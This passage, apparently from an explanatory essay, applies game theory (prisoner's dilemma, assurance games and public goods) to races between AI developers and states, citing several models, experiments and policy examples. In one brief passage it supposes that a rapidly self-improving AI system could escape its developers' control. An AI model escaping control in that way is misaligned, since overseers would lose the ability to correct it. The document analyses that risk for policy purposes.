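| **Low exposure**: holding back alone costs less | *S* rises to 24 | 0.30 |
| **Low advantage**: racing alone gains less | *T* falls to 36 | 0.40 |
| **Shared downside**: mutual racing is worse | *P* falls to 20 | 0.30 |

Each of these changes makes restraint risk-dominant. The last is an awkward goal, however, because companies that raced anyway would end up worse off.

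Ordinary institutions already create some of these conditions. Customers who pay more for safe products reward a careful company even when its rivals are careless, so it loses less by being careful alone. Liability for accidents reduces the advantage of cutting corners. Askell and colleagues think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect the pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people other than the customers.

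Two companies that are nearly level will find it harder to trust each other, since each knows that either could take the lead by racing alone. Differing views of risk also make trust harder. A company that thinks the danger is small sees little harm in breaking an understanding, and a more worried company that knows this will expect it to do so. OpenAI addressed the problem of close competitors in 2018 by pledging to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The pledge would give a company more reason to hold back, but only if that company believed OpenAI would keep it.

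The five conditions also affect one another. If a company shows more trust in a rival, the rival has more reason to trust it in return, and if it shows less, both may become less willing to cooperate. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend openness about intentions and actions, joint safety research, more outside oversight and rewards for meeting safety standards. They also want companies to correct false beliefs about how far their interests conflict. In an assurance game, correcting those beliefs could be enough by itself if the companies were racing only because they had misjudged one another.

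Their analysis assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledge may be wrong. It also assumes that each company understands what the other is doing. In practice, a company may not know whether a rival has fallen short of an agreement, and that uncertainty can itself reduce trust.

### Why assurance matters more than punishment

In an assurance game, a player that is confident the other will hold back gains nothing by racing, so the obstacle to restraint is a lack of information about the other side. Suppose Row thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Column is holding back. An inspection clears every developer that is holding back but catches only 60 per cent of those that are racing. If Column passes, Row's confidence rises to about 63 per cent, above the 53 per cent threshold. If both pass and each knows that the other's confidence has risen too,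 both can hold back, even though the inspection is imperfect and neither faces a penalty for racing.

Katzke and Futerman therefore see little need for strong enforcement between states. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about superintelligence, proposed in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman reject this proposal. They think that once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of conflict might be enough enforcement.

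Penalties can still help in an assurance game by making racing less attractive, which lowers *p*\*. But a state can also attack with the weapons it would use to punish a rival, so building them for enforcement may frighten the rival into racing. Assurance avoids this problem as long as the inspections do not reveal other secrets that a state relies on for its security.

Past industry self-regulation gives less support to relying on assurance alone. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose sanctions. If so, some companies would have cut corners without the threat of sanctions, even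 while the others behaved well, and their situation was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game.

Assurances between states can also lapse because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors, a difficulty that Rousseau's hunters do not have. A state content to hold back today may have a new government or new goals before the agreement has served its purpose. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidential elections every four years give the party in power reasons to favour short-term decisions over the country's long-term interest. A rival deciding whether to trust the United States has to estimate what both the current president and the next one will do.

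## When a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is an assurance game

When its rival is holding back, a developer does better by racing if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and by holding back too if it is an assurance game. Which game it is depends mainly on how much the developer gains by coming first and how much danger its racing adds. Much of the dispute over which game describes AI development is therefore about how large that gain and that danger are.

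### A rule for telling the games apart

Abraham and colleagues reduce the contest between two countries to four numbers. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, the benefit of adopting the technology later. If only one country races, the one that holds back still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance. If either country races, both face an expected loss *c* from dangers such as loss of control of the system, its misuse to make new weapons, and war between great powers. For example, a 10 per cent chance of losing 300 counts as 30.

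When both countries hold back, each expects the average of *A* and *B*. A country that races alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The difference between the two is

*T* − *R* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

The first bracket is the increase in the country's chance of winning, and the second is how much better winning is than losing. Their product is the average gain from racing alone. If this gain is greater than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

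If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, racing alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. Winning is worth 80 more than losing, so the gain is 16. With *c* = 10, the model produces the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma example, and with *c* = 30, those of the running assurance game example.

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate how much trust restraint requires, but it follows from their payoffs. Against a cautious rival, a racer loses *c* − 16. Against a racing rival, it gains 16, because the rival has already brought about the shared cost. Putting these two amounts into the formula for *p*\*, the lowest confidence at which holding back makes sense, gives 16/*c*:

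| Shared cost *c* | Game | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| **20** | Assurance game | 80% |
| **30** | Assurance game | 53% |
| **40** | Assurance game | 40% |
| **80** | Assurance game | 20% |

The race becomes an assurance game once *c* passes 16, but restraint is not risk-dominant until *c* passes 32. Between those values, two countries that trust each other can hold back, while a country with no idea what its rival will do should race.

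The boundary also depends on how much speed racing brings. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lone racer's chance of winning is about 82 or 68 per cent, depending on how decisive small differences in capability are. With the same prizes as before, the gain from racing alone is about 26 at the higher chance and about 14 at the lower. A shared cost of 20 would make the race a prisoner's dilemma in the first case and an assurance game in the second.

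However large *c* becomes, a country that is certain its rival will race does better by racing too. This is a consequence of the assumption that two racers cause no more danger than one, and it rules out a harmony game by construction. Suppose instead that the second racer adds a danger of its own. With the prizes above, each country should race only if the danger it adds is less than 16, which gives four possible games:

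| | Second racer adds less than 16 | Second racer adds more than 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer adds less than 16** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **First racer adds more than 16** | Assurance game | Harmony |

The assumption that the first racer causes all of the danger makes an assurance game easier to reach. If a mutual race lowers each country's payoff by 30, the countries are in an assurance game under this assumption. If each racer instead causes half of the danger, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country whose rival is cautious gets 61 by racing and 60 by being cautious too. A mutual race is equally bad in both cases, so evidence that a race would be terrible is not enough to tell which game the countries are in.

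### Equal rivals, leaders and laggards

Roussel and colleagues' model, published in May 2026 as a preprint without peer review, allows one state to be ahead. Its four variables are the capability gap in the leader's favor (Δ), the winner's advantage (*W*), the cost of losing control (*C*), and technological uncertainty (*σ*). *W* runs from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a safe victory, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W*, and a disaster −*C*.

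When *W* is 1, *C* is how much worse disaster is than defeat, divided by how much worse defeat is than victory. A government that considers domination by its rival about as bad as extinction has a *C* near zero. In practice, *σ* measures how often the weaker state can win by luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

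A winning state's system causes a disaster 15 per cent of the time if the state raced, but never if it was cautious. If two equal states race, the risk is therefore 15 per cent. If one of them holds back, it still wins 18 per cent of the time, so the risk falls to about 12 per cent. Holding back against a racer makes the world slightly safer, which it cannot do in the RAND model.

Consider two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. If both hold back, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average. Racing is therefore better than holding back only while *C* is below about 1.6 if the rival holds back, or below about 8.9 if the rival races. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6 and in an assurance game when it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each holds back whatever the other does.

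With the same payoffs, each state needs to be at least 79 per cent confident that the other will show restraint before it does so itself when *C* is 2, and 31 per cent confident when *C* is 4. Restraint becomes risk-dominant when *C* reaches about 2.9.

These boundaries are sensitive to the settings. Doubling *σ* to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of victory (*W* = 0.7), the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they note that median forecasts of extinction are closer to 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent risk, the assurance game would run from about 2.9 to about 5.2.

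Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds" according to which outcomes are stable. In Preemption both states race, in Trust they face an assurance game, in Safe Harmony both hold back, and in Subversion the leader holds back while the laggard races. The last is possible only when the states are unequal. The table applies their formulas to equal rivals and to a leader that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states did the same thing (Δ = 0.2):

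| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| ***C* = 1** | Preemption | Preemption |
| ***C* = 2** | Trust | Subversion |
| ***C* = 5** | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| ***C* = 10** | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

In the Subversion case, the laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states hold back. Racing alone raises this to 38 per cent. The risk of disaster is then just under 6 per cent, because a disaster can happen only if the laggard wins. With *C* at 2, the laggard accepts that risk. The leader could raise its own chance of winning from 62 back to 88 per cent by racing too, but it does better by holding back, because racing would increase the risk of disaster to 15 per cent.

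Inspections would do little here, because the leader already holds back and the laggard would race even if it were certain of that. Sharing the winnings could help, since the laggard in this example would also hold back if the loser could count on at least 35 per cent of the value of victory.

Preemption covers more cases than the prisoner's dilemma. When there is a clear leader and *C* = 1, for example, only the laggard has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, and it races whatever the leader does. The leader would hold back if the laggard did, but it races because the laggard will.

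### Doubts about the prize

Much of the case for racing depends on a large difference between *A* and *B*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge this case by changing the payoffs in steps. Their first two matrices, in which a lone racer gets 4 and two cautious states get 3 each, are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, they lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage.

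Besides the difficulty of keeping a lead, they cite Ding and Dafoe's historical argument that, judging by earlier general-purpose technologies, a state seems unlikely to turn an advance in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends on large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast AI can manufacture them.

Rapid self-improvement could give one state a large lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a dominant state must also control its AI. A system that improves very quickly is more likely to escape control, so the speed that could create a decisive lead also makes it less likely that anyone will be able to use that lead.

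They conclude that racing is no longer dominant in the third matrix, since a state facing a cautious rival gets 3 whether or not it races. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because a state facing a racing rival gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A state with even slight doubts about its rival would therefore race.

The game becomes an assurance game in the fourth matrix, where the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. Restraint is now the better choice for a state that is just over one-third confident its rival will also hold back, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers are meant to show little more than the order of the payoffs. They justify the increase by the benefits of cooperation, which could include joint safety research, shared protection against misuse and a lower risk of war. Two states that slowed down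 without working together would miss many of these benefits, so the fourth matrix best describes a choice between racing and active cooperation, which is harder to arrange than a pause.

With some payoffs, doubts about the prize can be enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the RAND example, suppose that the second country can catch up easily and so gets 60 instead of 20. The gain from racing alone falls from 16 to 8, which is now less than the shared cost of 10, so the countries are in an assurance game instead of a prisoner's dilemma.

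### Building a weapon and using it

Comparisons with nuclear weapons can support either game. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint on AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them and deter attack by threatening to retaliate. But people who fear AGI believe that building it is the same act as "firing" it, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of disaster is well above 50 per cent.

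*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong forum essay from later that year, uses the same observation to reach the opposite conclusion. Building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a bomb costs 1 and that a state with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. If only one state builds a bomb, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1.

Using nuclear weapons, however, is an assurance game if both states can retaliate, because neither wants to strike first unless it expects an attack. In the essay's example, a state that strikes a peaceful rival loses 2. If both strike, each loses 4, and a state that holds its fire while the other attacks loses 5. If building superintelligence is the same as using it, the better comparison is with using nuclear weapons, because the builder exposes itself to destruction, though by its own system instead of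 the enemy's missiles.

The essay supports the analogy with a small model. If neither side builds, both get 0. A victory is worth *V*, and a defeat costs the same amount. With probability *q*, the winner loses control of its system and both sides lose *D*. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, which is negative when

*q* > *V*/(*V* + *D*).

Above this level of risk, the game is an assurance game. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct if disaster is only as bad as victory is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the boundary is 10 per cent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 per cent.

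This condition does not depend on how bad defeat would be, so the fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse defeat would be, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, each side needs to be 44 per cent confident. If defeat is three times as bad, each needs to be 62 per cent confident. At the boundary between the two games, where the essay calls an agreement feasible, each side would have to be certain that the other will hold back.

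The essay's model is equivalent to Roussel and colleagues' model of two equal states, except that a lone racer always wins. With a 15 per cent risk of disaster, and a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, the essay's model requires 63 per cent confidence. Theirs requires 31 per cent, because a lone racer wins only 82 per cent of the time and so has less reason to break away.

Both models also assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author conceded that the result could change if a loser's system were dangerous too. Each side might then do best by holding back, no matter what the other did.

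### Whose beliefs fill the matrix

Players act on the payoffs they perceive, which may differ from the real ones, and an observer cannot infer either with certainty from watching a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their behaviour shows only what they think will win. Similarly, she argues, AI developers may be racing to acquire a technology without knowing whether it will benefit or harm them.

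Developers can end up in a race even if they are wrong about the prize. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog essay, argues that the race is a lasting prisoner's dilemma because developers believe that the first to succeed will gain security and enormous wealth. In overfishing, everyone can see the damage build up, and the reward for catching more shrinks as the fish disappear. The reward for leading in AI does not shrink in this way, and rivals cannot see much of what goes wrong inside a laboratory. However, the essay accepts that the race would become more like an assurance game if developers came to expect to lose control of what they built.

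Incidents that companies disclose, such as the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, show rivals some of the danger. But evidence that AI is powerful may not change the game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that understood AGI well enough to fear it would also see that economic and military supremacy was at stake. In the RAND model, doubling both *A* − *B* and *c* leaves the game and the required trust unchanged. To move the countries towards restraint, evidence has to raise their estimate of the danger relative to the prize, for example by showing that developers cannot reliably control their most capable systems.

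Little is known about how decision-makers compare the two. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero", and infers that these company heads should consider an agreement with China possible. That inference also depends on how they value disaster relative to victory, which a probability does not measure. One reader pointed out that a leader might have a personal reason to hurry, since superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

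Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern is growing, but weaker evidence about *C*, because *C* compares disaster with victory. A government that became more afraid of both disaster and defeat could have the same *C* as before. President Trump's fear of losing ground to China is consistent with this.

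### When the two sides see different games

The United States and China could be playing different games even if they agreed about the danger. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models, while China may care more about spreading and using them, in which case China would lose less by coming second.

Suppose that *A* is 100 for both countries and *B* is 20 for the United States but 60 for China, with a shared cost of 10. The United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever China does. China would get 80 from mutual restraint and 78 from racing alone, so it would prefer to hold back if the United States did. Since China can see that the United States will race, it races too, which gives it 70 instead of 62. Reassuring China about American intentions would not help, because China is right to expect the United States to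 race, so an agreement would have to change the American payoffs.

Countries that aren't in a prisoner's dilemma can still end up racing if they misjudge each other's beliefs. Suppose both put the shared cost at 30, but each thinks the other puts it at 10. Each then races because it expects its rival to, although both would have preferred restraint. Private evidence of danger doesn't solve this problem, because a country that learns from its own tests that the cost is 30 will still race if its rival doesn't know it has changed its mind. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise common knowledge: each country must recognise the danger, know that the other recognises it, and know that the other knows this.

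The opposite mistake hurts the more cautious side. If a country that puts the cost at 30 wrongly assumes that its rival does too, it may hold back while the rival races. It would then get 14, the worst payoff in its own table.

Misjudgements of this kind are more likely while nobody knows what AGI will be able to do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that the main dangers come from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She suggests that faster development could make relations between states more stable, because it would leave less time for miscalculation. But states would also have to accept the dangers of haste before they knew how large those dangers were. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development is already leading developers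 to cut corners.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state's decision to race may convince its rival that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible. In an assurance game, this could start a race that neither side wanted.

They therefore think it matters whether China is already racing. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available investment evidence supported the claim that it was. Later that year, the American Enterprise Institute cited Alibaba's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, as a reason not to stop. A company's investment plan is limited evidence of a government's intentions, but an American official who took it as proof that China was racing would have a reason to race in either game.

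## Public goods: safety that everyone enjoys and few pay for

A company that publishes a way to make AI systems safer helps its rivals too, and it cannot make them pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out. A stable climate has both properties. Ocean fish stocks are open to every country, but they are rival because each catch leaves less for the rest. An academic journal can serve any number of readers, but it is excludable because its publisher can turn away those who don't pay.

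Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in a 1954 article of only two and a half pages, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (Pickhardt 2009). Samuelson saw that people who expect to share the cost of a public good have a reason to understate how much they want it. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson extended the point to groups of all kinds, arguing that a common interest in a result does not by itself lead the members to work for it. Each member can free-ride, which means benefiting from what the others contribute.

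In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes a meeting in Venice where Chinese and Western scientists called AI safety as a whole a public good. But companies can sell some of that safety, since customers pay for a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, or that fall on outsiders such as the victims of fake intimate images.

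### Five firms and a common fund

Suppose that five firms each have 10 units of money, to keep or to give to a common programme of safety research. Every unit that a firm gives returns 0.4 to each of the five, itself included. A firm's payoff then depends on its own choice and on how many of the other four give:

| | No others give | One | Two | Three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm gives** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
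| **Firm keeps** | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

Each firm ends up with 20 units if all five give and 10 if none does. A lone free rider keeps its 10 units and collects 16 from the others' research, for a total of 26. A firm that gives its 10 units gets only 4 back, so it loses 6 by giving whatever the others do, and keeping the money is a dominant strategy. The payoffs are ordered *T* = 26 > *R* = 20 > *P* = 10 > *S* = 4, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

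The dilemma exists because each unit returns less than 1 to the firm that gives it but 2 to the group. If one firm had so much at stake that each unit returned 1.2 to it, that firm would give all 10 units even if nobody else gave any. It would end with 12, and each of the others with 14. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could act as such members by setting and enforcing safety standards for their own reasons, although they warn that powers acting separately may also intensify the race.

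Olson expected large groups to provide less, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. This reasoning applies poorly to safety research, since any number of developers can read the same paper. In the example, a firm loses 0.6 on every unit it contributes, whether it has four rivals or forty. Group size matters much more for some other kinds of safety.

### Sum, best shot and weakest link

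In Samuelson's theory, as in the common fund, the amount of the good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions can combine in other ways. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest counts. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on his own land, and the sea floods everyone through the lowest dike.

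Jack Hirshleifer found that people underprovide best-shot goods more severely than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and weakest-link goods less severely. For example, a best-shot safety method might cost 6 to develop and be worth 10 to each of five firms, with a second firm's attempt adding nothing. Each firm would rather pay than go without, but would prefer that another firm paid, which makes this a form of chicken. If the firms cannot agree on who pays, and each chooses at random with the equilibrium probability, each has about a 12 per cent chance of developing the method, and there is a 53 per cent chance that nobody does. With two firms, that chance would be 36 per cent.

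Free riding on a weakest-link good, by contrast, hurts the free rider at once. For example, a citizen who lowers his dike floods his own house. Hirshleifer thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

Published research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, resembles a sum when many small findings accumulate, and a best shot when one method makes the others unnecessary. Avoiding a catastrophe that any one developer could cause is a weakest-link good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the risk as depending on how far the most advanced firm has outpaced safety, so a firm that slows down does not reduce the risk while an equally advanced rival keeps going.

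The distinction is less clear in practice than in the models, because several reckless developers are probably worse than one. If each of five racers brought an independent 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23 per cent, and one firm's restraint would lower it to about 19 per cent. Safety would then depend partly on the sum of the firms' restraint, and each firm would again have some reason to leave restraint to the others.

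A single piece of safety work can involve both kinds of good. A developer can read a published safety method for free, but using it may take time and money. So a group of companies might solve the research problem together and still suffer a catastrophe because one of them didn't apply the solution.

### The minimum-effort experiments

Experiments show that large groups can fail badly at providing weakest-link goods, even though Hirshleifer's result suggests these should be the easy case. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known of these experiments. In each round, students simultaneously chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort.

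If everyone chose 7, each student earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Dropping to 1 while the others stayed at 7 cut a student's earnings from $1.30 to 70 cents. If students could choose only 1 or 7, the payoffs would be *R* = 1.30, *T* = *P* = 0.70 and *S* = 0.10, those of an assurance game. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the game back to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the least diligent hunter determines the chance of a catch.

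With these payoffs, *p*\*, the lowest confidence at which high effort makes sense, is 50 per cent. A student with one partner must be at least 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7. In a group of 15, the student must be at least 50 per cent sure that all 14 others will choose 7, which means being about 95 per cent sure of each one if their choices are independent.

In the groups of 14 to 16 students, efforts varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72 per cent of the students were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk. In the first round 84 per cent chose it, and by the fifth 96 per cent did. When the original cost returned, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but their recent success didn't give them enough confidence in one another to keep choosing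 7 once effort was costly again.

Some of them then played the same game in pairs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students met a new partner each round, their efforts varied with no clear trend. Crawford suggests that only students in fixed pairs chose their effort partly to influence their partner's next choice. A student who chooses 7 in one round can lead a single partner to choose 7 in the next, but in a group of 15 this fails if even one other person doesn't follow.

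Five AI companies fall somewhere between the two group sizes. Companies can also talk, and they have more at stake than students who could earn about $6 to $35 in a two-hour session. They can move in turn, too, as players did in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. Free riding in those experiments was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods, as the theory predicts. As in the two-player assurance game, a visible first move towards restraint gives the next player a reason to follow, which removes much of the uncertainty that made coordination fail in the large groups.

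Transparency after the fact may help less. In most of the minimum-effort games, the students learned only the lowest effort in their group. In a few games they learned everyone's effort, and Crawford concludes from these that the fuller information would have made little difference in the others.

### When a group must reach a target together

A slowdown may also resemble a threshold problem, in which developers need a certain amount of safety work before some dangerous point and it matters less who does it. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment of this type. Thirty groups of six students played ten rounds each. Every student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each round. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept what they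 had left. Otherwise, they lost all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

Five of the ten groups facing a 90 per cent risk reached the target. At 50 per cent, only one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent, none did.

If every student gave an equal share of the target, €20, each kept the other €20 for certain. If nobody gave anything, each could expect to keep €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. So only the groups at 90 per cent had a strong reason to pay, and half of them still failed. In those groups, if the other five students each gave €20, the sixth did better by giving €20 too, so reaching the target was an equilibrium. But giving nothing was also an equilibrium, because no single student could reach €120 alone. A student could also give less than a full share and hope that somebody else would cover the gap, a temptation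 that doesn't exist in the minimum-effort game.

A 10 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe could still justify restraint, because more is at stake than in the experiment. The students could lose only the money they had left. Paying €20 to avoid a 10 per cent risk is worthwhile if the possible loss is more than €200, and the victims of a catastrophe that killed people would lose far more than their savings. The experiment is too optimistic in another respect, because it offered no prize for coming first. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) point out in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that the winner of an AI race gains a large advantage. The players who give least to safety may therefore win something that the students could not.

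Communication seems to help with such risks. In the experiment reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and how they thought things were going. The messages helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but did not change the behavior of committed free riders. That would be enough for a good that depends on total contributions, where willing players can make up for unwilling ones, but it would not protect a weakest-link good from a single free rider.

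### More developers, and developers outside the bargain

If five firms each hold back with an independent probability of 0.9, all five do so only 59 per cent of the time. The chance falls quickly as developers join the field:

| Developers | Chance that all hold back, at 90% each | Reliability each needs for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 81% | 94.9% |
| **5** | 59% | 97.9% |
| **10** | 35% | 99.0% |
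| **20** | 12% | 99.5% |

Developers respond to the same evidence and to one another, so their choices are not independent. If each of five developers had a 90 per cent chance of holding back and they decided independently, the chance that all five would hold back is about 59 per cent. If a single alarming incident persuaded either all five or none, that chance would rise to 90 per cent. Shared evidence can therefore do more for a slowdown than making any one company more reliable.

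The same arithmetic applies to well-intentioned companies. Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five careful developers has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one releases it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, as a reason for binding rules even if AI firms were purely altruistic. Competition adds a separate effect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, having more teams also usually made the race more dangerous.

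Some developers are unlikely to join any agreement. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, are among the hardest to include. Anyone can then run the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind.

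Developers outside a slowdown agreement do not undermine it immediately if they trail the frontier. If the nearest one is six months behind, members can pause for about six months before it reaches the level where they stopped. They could pause for longer if followers depend on the leaders' methods and outputs, because the pause would then slow the followers too. But members lose more of their lead each month, which gives them a growing reason to resume. Open-weight releases can contribute to safety research, where everyone's work adds up, because outside researchers can examine the models closely. They can also weaken restraint, which depends most on the least careful developer.

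### Paying for safety and sharing it

Governments usually deal with free riding by taxing everyone and paying for the good themselves. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from governments, companies and charities for independent research on alignment. Such funds suit research because a few willing donors can pay for findings that benefit everyone. They are less suited to stopping a race. In the simplest version of the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed rate that the firms do not control. Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

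Some safety research also makes AI more capable, a problem that Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. For example, alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Entanglement gives companies a private reason to pay for safety work, but also a reason to keep the results secret, and it gives governments a reason not to share them with adversaries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that shared protocols and ways of verifying what AI developers do may still be suitable areas for cooperation.

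Incident reports are a public good that companies have reason to withhold. A company that reports a failure helps its rivals guard against it, but alone suffers the embarrassment and any lawsuits. Some companies share findings anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025 when they published the results of safety tests each had run on the other's models. A legal duty to report is more dependable because it also applies to the companies with the most to hide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

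Sharing can also serve as a reward. Han and colleagues model developers that help one another work faster, for example by exchanging knowledge or staff, but help only those that follow safety precautions. They find that in several scenarios such rewards can keep development safe while speeding it up. The careful developers in effect turn a public good into a club good, which outsiders cannot use. Restricting access this way is sensible for knowledge that mainly makes AI more capable, but not for a method of preventing catastrophe, because the careless developers it excludes are the ones most likely to need that method.

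### Conditional contributions and rules for all

A firm that fears exploitation can make its contribution depend on the others'. Suppose the five firms with the common fund can sign a contract that takes effect only if at least three join. With three members, each member gets 12 instead of 10, and each outsider gets 22. No member would leave, because the contract would lapse and that member's payoff would fall to 10. A fourth firm would not join, because its payoff would fall from 22 to 16.

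A contract that took effect only if all five firms signed would yield 20 each, and no firm could gain by refusing. But if one firm did refuse, the other four would be better off going ahead without it, and a firm that foresees this may refuse. For a weakest-link good, the three-firm contract would achieve nothing if either of the two firms outside it could cause the catastrophe, so a demand that all five sign is more credible.

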